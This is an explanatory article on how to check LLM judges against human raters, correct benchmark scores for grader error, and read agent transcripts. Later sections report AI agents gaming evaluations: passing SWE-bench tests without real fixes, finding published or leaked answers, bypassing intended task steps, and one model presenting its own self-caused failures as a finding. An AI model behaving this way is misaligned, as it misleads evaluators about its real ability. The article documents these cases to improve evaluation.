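Papers often report several coefficients side by side. Two of the most common are the *Pearson correlation*, which measures how closely two sets of scores follow a straight line when plotted against each other, and the *Spearman correlation*, which does the same with the scores' ranks. Rao and Callison-Burch show that for pass-or-fail grades these two are always equal. With only two possible grades, replacing them with ranks just gives the grades new names. Kendall's τ_b, the phi coefficient and the Matthews correlation coefficient also give the same number:

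φ = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FN)(FP + TN)(TP + FP)(FN + TN))

Here TP, TN, FP and FN are the numbers of true passes, true failures, false passes and false failures. The team's judge gets (114 × 64 − 16 × 6) / √(120 × 80 × 130 × 70), or 0.770. Listing all five in a paper would make one piece of evidence look like five.

Kappa equals phi when the judge and the human raters pass the same share of attempts, and is closer to zero otherwise. Rao and Callison-Burch treat the gap between the two as a measure of how far the judge's pass rate is from the human one, but it is not a sensitive measure. The team's judge passes 65% of the sample and the human raters pass 60%, a difference larger than the gain the team is trying to measure, yet kappa is 0.766 and phi is 0.770.

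The four counts are more informative than kappa or phi. If the judge had made 16 false failures and 6 false passes, both statistics would be the same, but the judge would be harsh instead of lenient. The combined table doesn't show whether the judge's actual errors fall evenly on the two versions.

### Ties and missing verdicts

Some judges may answer "cannot assess", for example when a transcript breaks off early. Rao and Callison-Burch work through an example with 100 items in which the judge and the person each abstain 20 times, 10 of them on the same items:

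| Treatment of abstentions | Items counted | Agreement | κ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave them out | 70 | 71% | 0.42 |
| Count them as "not met" | 100 | 70% | 0.39 |
| Keep them as a third category | 100 | 60% | 0.37 |

Leaving abstentions out measures how well the judge does when both it and the human rater give a verdict. Counting them as "not met" measures the accuracy of a score calculated that way. Keeping abstention as a third category also tests whether the judge abstains on the same items as people. A team should normally treat abstentions as its scoring script does, and report how many items the judge abstained on. Researchers rarely explained this choice in the 24 papers that Rao and Callison-Burch surveyed.

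Ties raise the same question when a judge compares two answers. *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (Han and Kim, 2026) compared five judges' verdicts on 4,000 pairs of answers from Chatbot Arena with visitors' votes. It used only pairs for which the visitor had chosen a winner, but a judge could declare a tie. A verdict also counted as a tie if it changed when the answers swapped places. Ties made up between 12 and 22% of each judge's verdicts, and all of them counted as disagreements, which partly explains why the kappas were so low, from 0.05 to 0.30.

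### When the scores are on a scale

A judge that rates answers from 1 to 5 can be consistently wrong and still have a perfect correlation with people:

| Attempt | A | B | C | D | E | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 2.4 |
| Judge | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 3.4 |

The judge gives every attempt one point more than the human raters do. Both the Pearson and the Spearman correlation are 1, because adding a constant keeps the pairs of scores on a straight line and the attempts in the same order. But the judge never gives the same score as the raters, so percent agreement is 0 and kappa is −0.25. If 3 were the pass mark, the raters would pass two of the five attempts and the judge would pass four.

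Ordinary kappa is too strict in another way, since it treats a 4 instead of a 5 as no better than a 1 instead of a 5. *Weighted kappa* takes the size of a disagreement into account. With the common quadratic weights, a two-point difference counts four times as much as a one-point difference:

weighted κ = 1 − (average squared difference) / (average squared difference expected by chance)

The chance value comes from pairing every human score with every judge score. In the example it is 3.08, so weighted kappa is 1 − 1/3.08, or 0.68. *Krippendorff's alpha* also compares observed disagreement with the disagreement expected by chance, but it can handle any number of raters and missing ratings. With squared differences, alpha is 0.65 here. Both values would be "substantial" on Landis and Koch's scale, although the judge is wrong about all five attempts. The average difference describes the problem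 much better, because it shows that the judge scores one point too high.

A model grader can put answers in roughly the right order while giving them the wrong scores. *LLM-as-a-Judge* (Pradhan, Ortan and colleagues, 2025) compared several models with human raters on a legal research product, using a scale from 1 to 4. Llama-2-70B gave the same score as the human raters only 26% of the time, with a kappa of 0.07, but its Spearman correlation with them was 0.68.

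Their best judge, GPT-4o, had a percent agreement of 56%, a kappa of 0.35, an alpha of 0.70, a Spearman correlation of 0.73 and a Gwet's AC2 (with quadratic weights) of 0.78. Pradhan and colleagues prefer AC2 when most items receive similar scores, because that imbalance has less effect on its estimate of chance agreement. A reader given only the kappa would think much less of the judge than a reader given only the AC2.

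| Measure | When it fits | What it can hide |
|---|---|---|
| Percent agreement | Any set of labels, as a first figure | Agreement by luck when one label is common |
| Cohen's kappa | Two raters; pass or fail, or unordered categories | The direction of errors and the size of disagreements |
| Weighted kappa | Two raters; an ordered scale such as 1 to 5 | A constant shift, which lowers it only partly |
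| Krippendorff's alpha | Several raters, or some ratings missing | Which rater is out of line |
| Pearson correlation | Numerical scores; whether they rise and fall together | Scores that are all too high, too low or too spread out |
| Spearman correlation | Ordered scores; whether the order is right | Any error that leaves the order unchanged |

### How the rating scale changes agreement

The range of the rating scale can affect measured agreement. In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had 12 graduate students and six models rate 150 items, 25 from each of six benchmarks, once on each of three scales (0–5, 0–10 and 0–100). Raters could use fractions on every scale. The researchers averaged the human scores and the model scores for each item, then compared the two averages using an *intraclass correlation*, which, unlike Pearson's correlation, falls when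 one side's scores are consistently higher.

| Items | 0–5 | 0–10 | 0–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 150 | 0.853 | 0.805 | 0.840 |
| Similarity of sentences (STS-B) | 0.905 | 0.878 | 0.928 |
| Summaries (SummEval) | 0.582 | 0.463 | 0.567 |
| Open-ended conversation (MT-Bench) | 0.517 | 0.570 | 0.470 |

The 0–5 scale did best overall and 0–10 worst, but the order differed between benchmarks, and each benchmark contributed only 25 items. The differences between scales are also small compared with other sources of variation. Changing only the temperature of one judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, caused its agreement with people on the 0–100 scale to range from 0.704 to 0.784. The study gives good reason to keep the scale fixed when comparing judges, but it is weaker evidence that 0–5 is best for any particular benchmark.

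The table also shows that combining different kinds of items can make agreement look better. The overall intraclass correlation on the 0–5 scale was 0.853, but it was below 0.6 on three of the six benchmarks. An intraclass correlation is high when items differ a lot compared with how much raters disagree, and items from six unrelated benchmarks differ a great deal. The models' average scores were closer to the people's on MT-Bench than on any other benchmark, differing by 8.5% of the scale's length, but the intraclass correlation there was the lowest, probably because the answers were of similar quality.

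### Correlation first, then agreement

*Judge's Verdict* (Han, Titericz Junior and colleagues, 2025) used both kinds of measure to test 54 LLM judges on 1,994 answers to questions about documents. Three trained people compared each answer with a reference answer and scored it 0, 0.5 or 1. They first completed a pilot of 350 tasks and needed 80% accuracy to continue.

In the first step, a judge needed a Pearson correlation of at least 0.80 with the average human score, and 36 judges passed. In the second, the researchers calculated the judge's average kappa with the three people and compared it with the people's kappas with one another:

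z = (κ of the judge − average κ between people) / standard deviation of κ between people

A judge counted as "human-like" if its z was between −1 and 1, and "super-consistent" if its z was higher. Of the 36 judges, 27 passed, 23 as human-like and 4 as super-consistent. The other nine had a z below −1. One of them was GPT-4o, which had a correlation of 0.818 but a kappa of 0.728 and a z of −1.55.

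The second step alone would have selected the same judges, because all 18 that failed the correlation test had z-scores below −2 and would have failed the agreement test too. Correlation is still useful as a quick first check to discard poor judges. The verbal labels for kappa can mean little. One small model's kappa of 0.615 counted as "substantial", but its z-score was −7.8.

The exact boundary of −1 is less well supported, because the standard deviation is calculated from only three numbers, one for each pair of the three people. The published figures are also slightly inconsistent. The reported average kappa between people is 0.801, but a judge with a kappa of 0.780 has a z of −0.04, which implies an average close to 0.78.

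Han and colleagues leave open whether super-consistent judges, which exceed the human level of agreement, are more reliable than people or simply miss subtleties. Exceeding that level is not remarkable in itself, because a judge could do so by always giving the consensus answer. It would then disagree with a person only when that person departed from the consensus, whereas two people can disagree when either of them does.

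### Agreement on rankings

Many studies check whether a judge ranks systems in the same order as people do, not whether it agrees with people on single attempts. A judge can match people's rankings but often disagree with them on single attempts, because a system's score averages many verdicts and random mistakes largely cancel out. If people prefer system A to system B 60% of the time and an error-prone judge picks A 55% of the time, both rank A first.

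Han and Kim's study shows that a judge's kappa is only loosely connected to how closely its ranking of systems matches the human ranking. They ranked nine systems and measured agreement between the rankings using *Kendall's τ*, the share of pairs of systems in the same order minus the share in the opposite order. Two judges with kappas of only 0.27 and 0.30 each had a τ of 0.89, with 34 of the 36 pairs in the human order. The judge with a kappa of 0.05 had a τ of 0.17, with 21 pairs in the human order.

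A high correlation over a few systems is weak evidence of agreement because a judge can match the human ranking by chance. A random order matches it half the time with two systems and one time in six with three. With five systems, a Pearson correlation of 0.9 between the judge's scores and the human scores has a 95% confidence interval from about 0.09 to 0.99. Even with nine systems, Han and Kim could not tell from the rankings whether the judges' disagreements with people were random or systematic, though a separate analysis found that most judges favoured certain companies' models.

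The correlation is also weak evidence that the judge agrees with people about any one system. *FindLink* (2026), which tests how well models assess connections between scientific findings, reports a correlation of 0.958 between human and judge averages for 12 systems. One of them, Hunyuan-7B, received an average of 3.48 out of 5 from people and 2.25 from the judge.

Adding systems helps only if they are close enough in quality to be hard to rank. *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (2025), which discusses LLM judges for search engines, warns that including systems of widely different quality can raise the correlation even if the judge can't tell the best ones apart. Suppose the team added three weak agents that both the people and the judge scored at 10%, 20% and 30%. If the people gave the old version 60% and the new one 64%, while the judge gave them 64% and 60%, the correlation over the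 five agents would be 0.99 even though the judge picked the wrong version.

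## When a grader agrees with people and the score is still wrong

The team's judge agrees with the human reference set on 89% of attempts. But if most of its mistakes favour one version of the agent, it can still rank the worse version first.

### Twenty-one judges on three benchmarks

In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 LLM judges from nine providers and collected about 541,000 judgments. The judges compared pairs of answers from three benchmarks. MT-Bench tests whether a judge shares people's preferences, JudgeBench tests whether it picks the objectively correct answer, and RewardBench tests whether it can tell a chosen answer from a rejected one.

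On MT-Bench, every judge's kappa was 33.8 to 41.3 points below its percent agreement. The average difference was 39 points there, 24 on JudgeBench and 10 on RewardBench. Norman and colleagues attribute the MT-Bench gap to the benchmark's three labels, which they treat as equally common, so that a guess would be right a third of the time. Their own numbers don't fit this. With pₒ for observed agreement and pₑ for chance agreement, the gap is

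pₒ − κ = pₑ(1 − pₒ) / (1 − pₑ)

If chance agreement is one third, the reported agreement of 80 to 85% gives a kappa of 0.70 to 0.78, only 7.5 to 10 points lower. The reported kappas are near 0.48, which would require chance agreement of 62 to 71%. Either one label is much more common than the paper suggests, or the two figures don't cover the same verdicts. The gap between agreement and kappa also shrinks to zero as agreement approaches 100%, so a reader can't convert a published percentage into a kappa by subtracting a fixed amount.

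The choice of benchmark changed which judges looked best. Llama 3.3 70B ranked 5th on MT-Bench and 19th on JudgeBench, while MiniMax M2.7 went from 16th to 5th. Only Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro stayed in the top three on all three benchmarks. The judges' kappas all fall within 13.5 points on MT-Bench, so small differences decide the order, but they span 60 points on JudgeBench. Three successive OpenAI models, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4, had kappas of 0.31, 0.49 and 0.61 on JudgeBench but 0.45, 0.45 and 0.46 on MT-Bench. A team that used only MT-Bench would have seen almost no reason to prefer the newest model.

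Some judges were biased but so consistent that grading the same outputs twice would not have revealed the problem. Evaluators measure position bias by showing the judge each pair of answers in both orders, so a fair judge should pick each position half the time. Qwen 3 8B, a small open model, had a test–retest reliability of 0.992, the highest in the study, but one position won 69% of its comparisons. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the figures were 0.988 and 62.5%.

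Most judges were less consistent on harder questions. Swapping the order of the answers changed a median of 9% of verdicts on MT-Bench and 17% on the harder JudgeBench. For Llama 3.3 70B, the share rose from 8% to 25%, so a check on easy questions would have missed most of the problem. All 21 judges showed a negligible preference for longer answers, a bias that earlier research had often reported. That result comes from a single prompt template, with reasoning switched off in models that normally reason before they answer.

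Norman and colleagues propose five minimum steps before anyone relies on an LLM judge:

1. Report kappa or Krippendorff's alpha next to percent agreement, and treat the chance-corrected figure as the main one.
2. Show each pair of answers in both orders, and report how far the first position's win rate is from 50%.
3. Repeat the judging at least three times at temperature zero, with caching switched off.
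4. Test the judge on at least two benchmarks, one based on preferences and one on correctness.
5. If test–retest reliability is above 0.95, check that position bias is below 0.10 before calling the judge reliable.

The limit of 0.10 is generous, since a judge just under it picks the answer in one position almost 60% of the time. Kappa also has a drawback as the main figure, because it can be low despite high agreement when nearly all the labels are the same. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) therefore reports percent agreement with two other coefficients instead. One of them, PABAK, assumes 50% chance agreement when there are two labels. It then equals 2pₒ − 1, where pₒ is the observed agreement, so 98% agreement always gives 0.96.

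The more serious omission for the team is that no step compares the judge's ratings with human ratings of the team's own attempts, separately for each version.

### Correcting a score for the judge's mistakes

The effect of a judge's mistakes on a score depends on two rates. The *true positive rate* (TPR) is the share of good attempts that the judge passes, and the *false positive rate* (FPR) is the share of bad attempts that it passes. The judge's passes come from both groups, so

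observed rate = true rate × TPR + (1 − true rate) × FPR

Solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (observed rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

In the reference set, the judge passed 114 of the 120 good attempts and 16 of the 80 bad ones, so its TPR is 0.95 and its FPR is 0.20. The old version's 60% becomes (0.60 − 0.20) / 0.75, or 53.3%, and the new version's 64% becomes 58.7%. Both scores fall because the judge wrongly passes more attempts than it wrongly fails.

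The gap between the versions grows from 4 points to 5.3. When a judge makes the same mistakes on two systems, the formula implies that

observed gap = true gap × (TPR − FPR)

A judge that makes mistakes at the same rates on two systems therefore makes them look more alike than they are. The effect can be large when the judge is very lenient. *LLM-As-a-Judge Evaluations*, from AICET, a research centre at the National University of Singapore, describes 14 models that wrote feedback on 366 faulty Python programs and then judged one another's feedback. The judges accepted over 96% of the valid feedback but caught less than 25% of the invalid feedback. A judge with a TPR of 0.96 and an FPR of 0.75 would give a score of 93.9% to a model whose feedback is valid 90% of the time, and 91.8% to a model whose feedback is valid 80% of the time. The ten-point gap would shrink to about two points, even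 though the judge would agree with people on 89% of the better model's output.

Taking the majority verdict of all 14 judges only reduced the largest error in any model's estimated quality from 17.6% to 14.8%, because a majority will seldom reject invalid feedback when each judge misses most of it. Rejecting feedback that at least four judges had flagged cut the largest error to 2.8%. Using human labels to estimate each judge's TPR (the share of valid feedback it accepts) and TNR (the share of invalid feedback it catches) cut the error to 1.2%, but the labeling took about 200 hours. The threshold of four suits these judges and this task, so another team would have to find its own.

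A grader's error rates on one benchmark may not apply to another. *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* (Casey, Roberts and colleagues, 2026) describes how the software company Verint chose a new model for a question-answering service used by contact-centre staff. Three people graded a sample of answers without seeing the automated verdicts. Verint's best automated grader passed 37.5% of the wrong answers on the company's test set (90% interval 19 to 58%) and 10% of those on HotpotQA, a public benchmark (90% interval 1 to 28%). With these rates, an observed score of 80% would mean a true score of 80% on the company's questions and 89% on HotpotQA. The intervals overlap, so part of the difference between the rates may be chance.

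The researchers dropped a third test set because it had too few wrong answers to estimate the false positive rate. Any benchmark that a system nearly always passes will have the same problem. Another grader, a standard measure of relevance, passed 81% of both the correct and the wrong answers on the company's test set, because a wrong answer can be just as relevant as a right one. TPR − FPR is then practically zero, and no formula can recover the true score.

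### When the mistakes favour one system

Casey and colleagues estimated the error rates once for each test set and reused them for every model. This saves a great deal of labelling, but it is only correct if the grader makes the same mistakes on every model. The team labelled 100 attempts from each version, so it can check:

| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Good attempts that the judge passes | 57 of 60 | 57 of 60 |
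| Bad attempts that the judge passes | 5 of 40 | 11 of 40 |
| Judge's score over five runs | 60% | 64% |
| Corrected with shared error rates | 53.3% | 58.7% |
| Corrected with each version's own rates | 57.6% | 54.1% |

The false positive rate is 0.125 for the old version and 0.275 for the new one. Correcting each score with its own rate gives (0.60 − 0.125) / 0.825, or 57.6%, for the old version and (0.64 − 0.275) / 0.675, or 54.1%, for the new one, so the old version now scores higher. Perhaps the new version describes its failures more convincingly. The risk of such a reversal is greater when a judge compares models from different companies, since Han and Kim found that most of their judges favoured some companies' models.

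But the split is uncertain. If the judge's false positive rate were 0.20 for both versions, the difference between two samples of 40 would have a standard error of √(0.2 × 0.8 × 2/40), or 0.089. The observed difference of 0.15 gives a z of about 1.7 and a p-value of about 0.09. The corrected gap of −3.5 points has a standard error of about 6.5 points, so its 95% interval runs from roughly −16 to +9. The new version could be much worse than the old one or clearly better.

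With five runs of each version, the gap in the judge's scores has a standard error of 1.05 points. The runs measure precisely how often the judge passes each version, but more of them can't show how often it should. For that, the team needs people to label more bad attempts. It would need about 110 from each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference like the one between 0.125 and 0.275. Since about 40% of attempts are bad, people would have to label about 275 attempts per version.

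### Adding the average difference

The team can also correct the scores without estimating a TPR or an FPR. For each labelled attempt, it subtracts the judge's verdict from the human one, counting a pass as 1 and a failure as 0. It then adds the average difference to the judge's score:

corrected score = judge's average over all attempts + average of (human label − judge's label)

In the old version's sample, people passed 60 attempts and the judge passed 62, so the average difference is −2 points and the corrected score is 58%. In the new version's sample, people passed 60 and the judge passed 68, so the correction lowers the judge's score from 64% to 56%. The old version again scores higher, by 2 points.

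This is the basic form of *prediction-powered inference*. It works with scores on a scale as well as with passes and failures. It needs no assumptions about the judge's mistakes, provided that the labelled attempts are a random sample of the system's attempts. If the judge is too generous on average, the correction estimates the excess from the sample and subtracts it.

The standard error of the corrected gap is about 4.8 points. With the human labels alone, both versions would score 60%, and the standard error of the gap would be 6.9 points. The judge's verdicts on the other attempts therefore help despite its mistakes, but the 95% interval for the corrected gap still runs from about −11 to +7 points. The team would have to label about 740 attempts per version to bring the standard error down to 2 points, assuming that the judge's mistakes on different attempts are independent. Improving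 the judge might take less work, because the correction needs fewer labels when the judge makes fewer mistakes.

### Testing a claim with an imperfect judge

Sometimes the question is whether one system meets a standard, such as failing fewer than half of its tasks. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, developed a test for such claims that allows for the uncertainty in the judge's error rates. They count failures instead of passes. Let t be the share of bad attempts that the judge fails and f the share of good attempts that it fails. If the true failure rate were exactly at the limit α, the judge would report a failure rate of

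α′ = f + (t − f) × α

The judge's reported rate must be far enough below α′ that chance is an unlikely explanation. With a 5% risk of approving a system that misses the standard, the cut-off is

α′ − 1.645 × √( α′(1 − α′)/n + α² × t(1 − t)/n_bad + (1 − α)² × f(1 − f)/n_good )

Here n is the number of attempts that only the judge graded, and n_bad and n_good are the numbers of attempts that people labelled bad and good. The first term under the root accounts for chance variation in the judge's score. The other two account for error in t and f, and having the judge grade more attempts doesn't shrink them.

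Suppose the team wants to claim that the new version fails fewer than half of its tasks. With both versions' labels combined, t is 0.80 and f is 0.05, so α′ is 42.5%. If the team treats the judge's score as 400 independent verdicts, the cut-off is 36.8%. The judge reports a failure rate of 36%, so the claim passes. If the team uses only the new version's labels, t falls to 0.725 and the cut-off to 31.3%, and the claim no longer passes. The test's guarantee depends on using error rates that apply to the system being tested.

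Feng and colleagues tested the method on data about toxic comments, hate speech and the safety of model responses. It detects more than human labels alone if the judge is good enough, but using only the labels works better when the judge is poor. All the practical methods fell well short of an ideal test in which the judge's error rates were known exactly. Prediction-powered inference was often better than their method at confirming that a system met the standard. Feng and colleagues accept this because their method shows what kind of mistakes a judge makes, which helps in choosing a better one.

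### When the people are wrong

All these corrections assume that the human labels are correct, but *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) shows that even leading experts make mistakes. Specialists contributed 50 unpublished research problems in theoretical physics, each with an answer that is easy to check and hard to guess. The best agent, GPT-6 Astra with OpenAI's Codex scaffold, solved 49 of them. The researchers had at first marked several of these 49 answers wrong. When they went back to the experts, they found subtle errors in the original solutions, and each corrected solution matched the agent's answer.

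A wrong reference answer lowers the score of only those agents that get the problem right. If three of the 50 reference answers had stayed wrong, a perfect agent would have scored 94%, while an agent that couldn't solve those three problems would have lost nothing. These errors therefore hide differences between strong and weak agents, and they matter most when the best agents are close to full marks.

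A score can also be wrong because of how a task is worded. After the final runs, an automated analysis found two problems that didn't fully specify their conventions. The researchers changed the grading key to accept the choices the tested agents had made. An agent tested later could make a different but equally legitimate choice and lose the point.

Reference answers can also be incomplete. Verint tested one grader that compared each answer with the reference answer and another that used the full source text. In small samples, using the source text reduced the false positive rate from 50% to 37.5% on the company's test set and from 30% to 10% on HotpotQA. The grader that used the source text also accepted slightly more of the correct answers on both.

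People who look for mistakes in a reference set usually start with the cases where it disagrees with the grader. Every correction they make then moves the labels towards the grader, because they never see the cases where both are wrong. This risk is small in TheoPhysEval, since an expert and an agent would rarely arrive at the same wrong number by accident, but it is much greater when there are only two possible labels. For example, a confident summary of a booking that doesn't exist could fool both the team's judge and its raters.

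The team should therefore recheck its 22 disagreements along with a random sample of the 178 agreements. If only four of the new version's 11 false passes turned out to be good attempts, its corrected score would rise from 54.1% to 58.7%, and it would be ahead of the old version again.

### When the grader checks less than people care about

A grader can apply its criteria correctly and still pass work that people would reject. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, studied this in *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026). On SWE-bench Verified, an agent's solution is scored as correct if it passes unit tests. In the open-source project that the problem comes from, the solution would be submitted as a pull request (PR), and a maintainer would decide whether to merge it into the code.

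Four maintainers from three of the benchmark's 12 projects reviewed 296 solutions by five models released between mid-2024 and late 2025. They didn't know who or what had written each one. They also reviewed 47 of the original human solutions, which the projects had merged, and accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so a model with a 34% acceptance rate would get an adjusted rate of 50%. The adjusted rates averaged 24 points below the benchmark scores, and about half of the solutions that passed the tests would not have been merged.

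The adjustment uses the correction formula with a TPR of 0.68 and an FPR of zero. It assumes that maintainers sometimes reject good work but never accept bad work. If they did accept some bad work, the true gap would be larger. The 68% is based on 47 solutions, so its 95% interval runs from about 55 to 81%. That would put the adjusted gap anywhere from about 17 to 30 points, compared with 35 points without any adjustment. METR's published intervals don't include this uncertainty.

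METR also checked whether the tests had failed valid solutions. Maintainers reviewed 31 failed solutions to 27 problems and found valid solutions to only one of the problems. The tests were therefore much more likely to pass solutions a maintainer would reject than to fail solutions a maintainer would accept.

The conditions differed from normal work. The maintainers couldn't run the projects' automated checks, although they knew the solutions had passed a set of tests, and METR told them not to ask for new tests. The agents had one attempt each, while a human developer would usually get comments and revise. METR doesn't claim that the models were incapable of writing acceptable code, and it expects better instructions could fix many of the problems. There was some evidence that the maintainers' acceptance rate was rising 9.6 points a year more slowly than the benchmark score, but this largely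 disappeared when METR looked only at the models that had been the best at their release.

Epoch AI judged models by the standard it sets for its own staff. In its October 2026 round, summarised in *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026), six models attempted 11 tasks from the organisation's work, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles. A model's score is the share of requirements its work meets. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with 65% each. Epoch would still have rejected every piece of work or sent it back for revision. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the output limit so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer, then presented these failures as a finding about the models it was testing.

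Epoch tested newer models in November, and Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that again none of the six met the standard. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, although the two were roughly level at the top of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. An overall index can hide differences that matter for particular work. For the previous pair of models, Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra was two points ahead of Fable 5.1 overall but three points behind on software engineering.

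The 17-point difference calls for some caution. With 11 equally weighted tasks, as in October, one task could move a model's average by up to 9 points. Epoch also removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually did it acceptably on the first attempt. Removing such tasks keeps the test useful for tracking what models still can't do, but it makes the average a poor estimate of how much of Epoch's work they could do.

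A defender of these benchmarks could reply that no grader made a mistake. SWE-bench's tests are designed to check whether a solution works, not its style. The index combines benchmark results and does not measure how well a model does Epoch's work. On this view, the benchmarks measure something narrow, and anyone who reads more into the scores is at fault.

This is right for some of the rejections in METR's study. Maintainers turned down many solutions because the code was wordy or didn't follow the project's conventions. But they rejected others because the solution didn't fix the problem or broke other code, and a benchmark about fixing problems should have failed those too. Even when METR counted every solution that a maintainer considered at least 80% of the way to being acceptable, the models' scores were only about half of their benchmark scores.

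A test that measures only part of what matters can also distort a comparison between systems. METR found GPT-5 considerably weaker than Anthropic's models on code quality, so a test that ignores quality understates the gap a maintainer would see between them.

The team can separate the two problems by asking its raters whether each attempt meets the benchmark's written criteria and whether they would have accepted the work from a colleague. If the judge disagrees with the raters on the first question, the team needs to correct the scores or improve the judge. If the judge agrees with them on the first question but the new version does worse on the second, the team needs a benchmark with broader criteria before it chooses between the versions.

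## Reading transcripts to explain a score

Marius Buleandra, who helps Anthropic's customers build and test agents, compared a new model with its predecessor on a data-analysis test. The new model scored nine points higher. Buleandra was about to report this to the company's research team as a real gain in ability, but he read the transcripts first. The new model tended to add a LIMIT clause to its database queries, which caps the number of rows returned. Queries with this clause happened to avoid a defect in the harness. Once Buleandra repaired the harness, much of the gain disappeared.

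He told this story in a talk, and Arize's *Tips from Anthropic on building agent evals you can trust* retells it. Arize sells software for inspecting transcripts, so it has an interest in the story's lesson, and it doesn't say what the defect was or how much of the gain remained. The harness may have lost part of any very large result. If so, the new model was sensible to cap the rows, and the comparison was misleading because the old model's score was too low.

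Like the memory limit on Terminal-Bench, the defect could have escaped the other two checks. In an A/A test, two copies of one model would write similar queries and run into the defect about equally often. Human raters would have agreed with the grader that an answer based on incomplete data was wrong. Changing how the harness handled large results would have exposed the defect, but someone would have had to suspect it before trying that.

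### Checking that the record is complete

The team with the 400-task benchmark has 4,000 attempts from its five runs of each version, so it should first check that it has 4,000 transcripts. An attempt that crashed may not have left a transcript, and crashed attempts are the most likely to reveal a fault in the harness.

The team should then open a few transcripts and check that they contain everything the agent received. This can be hard because the instructions may come from a mix of the benchmark, the scaffold and the model's provider. Kirgis and colleagues call missing context the most common obstacle to this kind of analysis. Without the full instructions, for example, a reader can't tell whether an agent that took a shortcut was breaking a rule.

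The record also needs the complete result of every tool call, the reason the attempt ended, and the grader's input, criteria and verdict. Some logging software shortens long tool results to save space, which would hide a defect like Buleandra's. Arize warns against using the same "failed" label for a service timeout, an expired password, an out-of-date database and a bad decision by the agent, because the score then mixes the agent's ability with the reliability of the systems it depends on.

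### Choosing what to read

It is best to start with ordinary attempts, perhaps ten passes and ten failures from each version, chosen at random. Someone who starts with the strangest failures won't know what is normal. For example, a reader who finds three error messages in a failed attempt may blame them for the failure, but successful attempts may contain just as many.

After that, the team can choose transcripts that are more likely to reveal a problem:

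| What to read | What it may reveal |
|---|---|
| Flipped tasks, with both attempts side by side | Why the two versions' scores differ |
| The highest-scoring attempts | Shortcuts and broken rules |
| Tasks that no agent passes | Impossible tasks and faulty graders |
| Very short attempts | Refusals, crashes and answers copied from somewhere |
| Very long attempts | Loops, broken tools and limits that cut the agent off |

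Tasks whose result flipped between versions are the most useful for explaining a gap, but many of them flipped only by chance, since two runs of the old version differ on almost as many tasks as the two versions do. With five runs of each version, the team can begin with tasks that the old version always failed and the new one always passed, since chance is unlikely to explain those. Because readers who expect to find a cause usually find something, the team can also hide which version produced each transcript and mix in some pairs from the old version's A/A test. If readers find a supposed cause as often in those pairs as in the pairs that compare the two versions, it doesn't explain the gap.

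The highest scores deserve attention because rule-breaking can put an attempt at the top of the ranking, as in the flight-delay experiment. On a pass-or-fail benchmark, the nearest equivalent to a top score is a pass on a task that every other agent fails, especially if the agent that passes is otherwise weak.

When a leading model fails every one of many attempts at a task, Anthropic considers a broken task the most likely reason. An audit of Terminal-Bench found that an agent could fail because the instructions didn't say where to save a script, but the tests checked only one location. Kirgis and colleagues also looked for tasks that more capable agents failed more often than weaker ones, which would be strange if the task were fair.

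For each transcript or pair, the reader should record where the paths parted, what caused the difference and whether the grade was right. The team's notes might look like this:

| Task | Where the paths parted | Cause | Was the grade right? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 | Same search, but only the new version got any results | Harness | Yes, the old version's answer was wrong |
| 87 | Only the new version checked the fare rules | Agent | Yes |
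| 140 | Nowhere important, since both made the correct booking | Judge | No, the old version should have passed |

The parting point is the first difference between two transcripts that affected the result, such as a different decision or tool reply, and is rarely the first difference in wording. For failures, Anthropic suggests asking whether the grade seems fair, meaning it is clear what the agent got wrong and why.

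METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how this reading fits into a full evaluation. METR staff first try each model on a small development set of tasks to choose a scaffold and fix spurious failures. They then run the model six times on every task in a separate, larger set. Software and staff flag suspicious runs, and several people check these before METR finalises any change to a score. METR also checks whether the model had a large enough token budget. The process usually takes at least one to two weeks.

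### When a score is too high

A score can be too high because an agent found the answers, took a shortcut around the intended work, or satisfied a faulty grader. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, searched its old transcripts for such cases. *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations* (Hamin and Edelman, 2025) defines cheating as exploiting a gap between what a task is meant to measure and how it is implemented, in a way that invalidates the measurement. This includes actions that no explicit rule forbade.

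| Benchmark | What the agent did | Share of attempts that succeeded this way |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench (security puzzles) | Found published answers or walkthroughs | 0.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Read a later version of the code | 0.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Satisfied the tests without properly fixing the problem | 0.2% |
| CVE-Bench, internal version (attacks on known software flaws) | Caused the required effect without using the flaw | 4.8% |

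People confirmed every case, but the search may have missed others, so these figures are lower bounds. They are also averages across models, which can be small even when the effect on one model is large. CAISI examined five models' attempts at 498 SWE-bench Verified tasks and found five that passed the tests without a real fix. All five came from OpenAI's o4-mini, so the average rate was 0.2% but o4-mini's score was one percentage point too high. That error would matter in a comparison with a model one or two points away.

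On CVE-Bench, the problem was instead concentrated in particular tasks. Several of the 15 tasks had loopholes that more than one model found, so repairing a few tasks would remove most of the inflation for all the models.

Answers can leak from the test environment as well as from the internet. CAISI found that agents had obtained a Cybench solution from a configuration file accidentally left within their reach. According to NIST, the standards institute that houses CAISI, blocking a website that hosted many benchmarks lowered performance on them by about 15%. Kirgis and colleagues describe a subtler shortcut, in which an agent was supposed to reproduce a figure from a scientific paper by running the code but read the accompanying text files instead.

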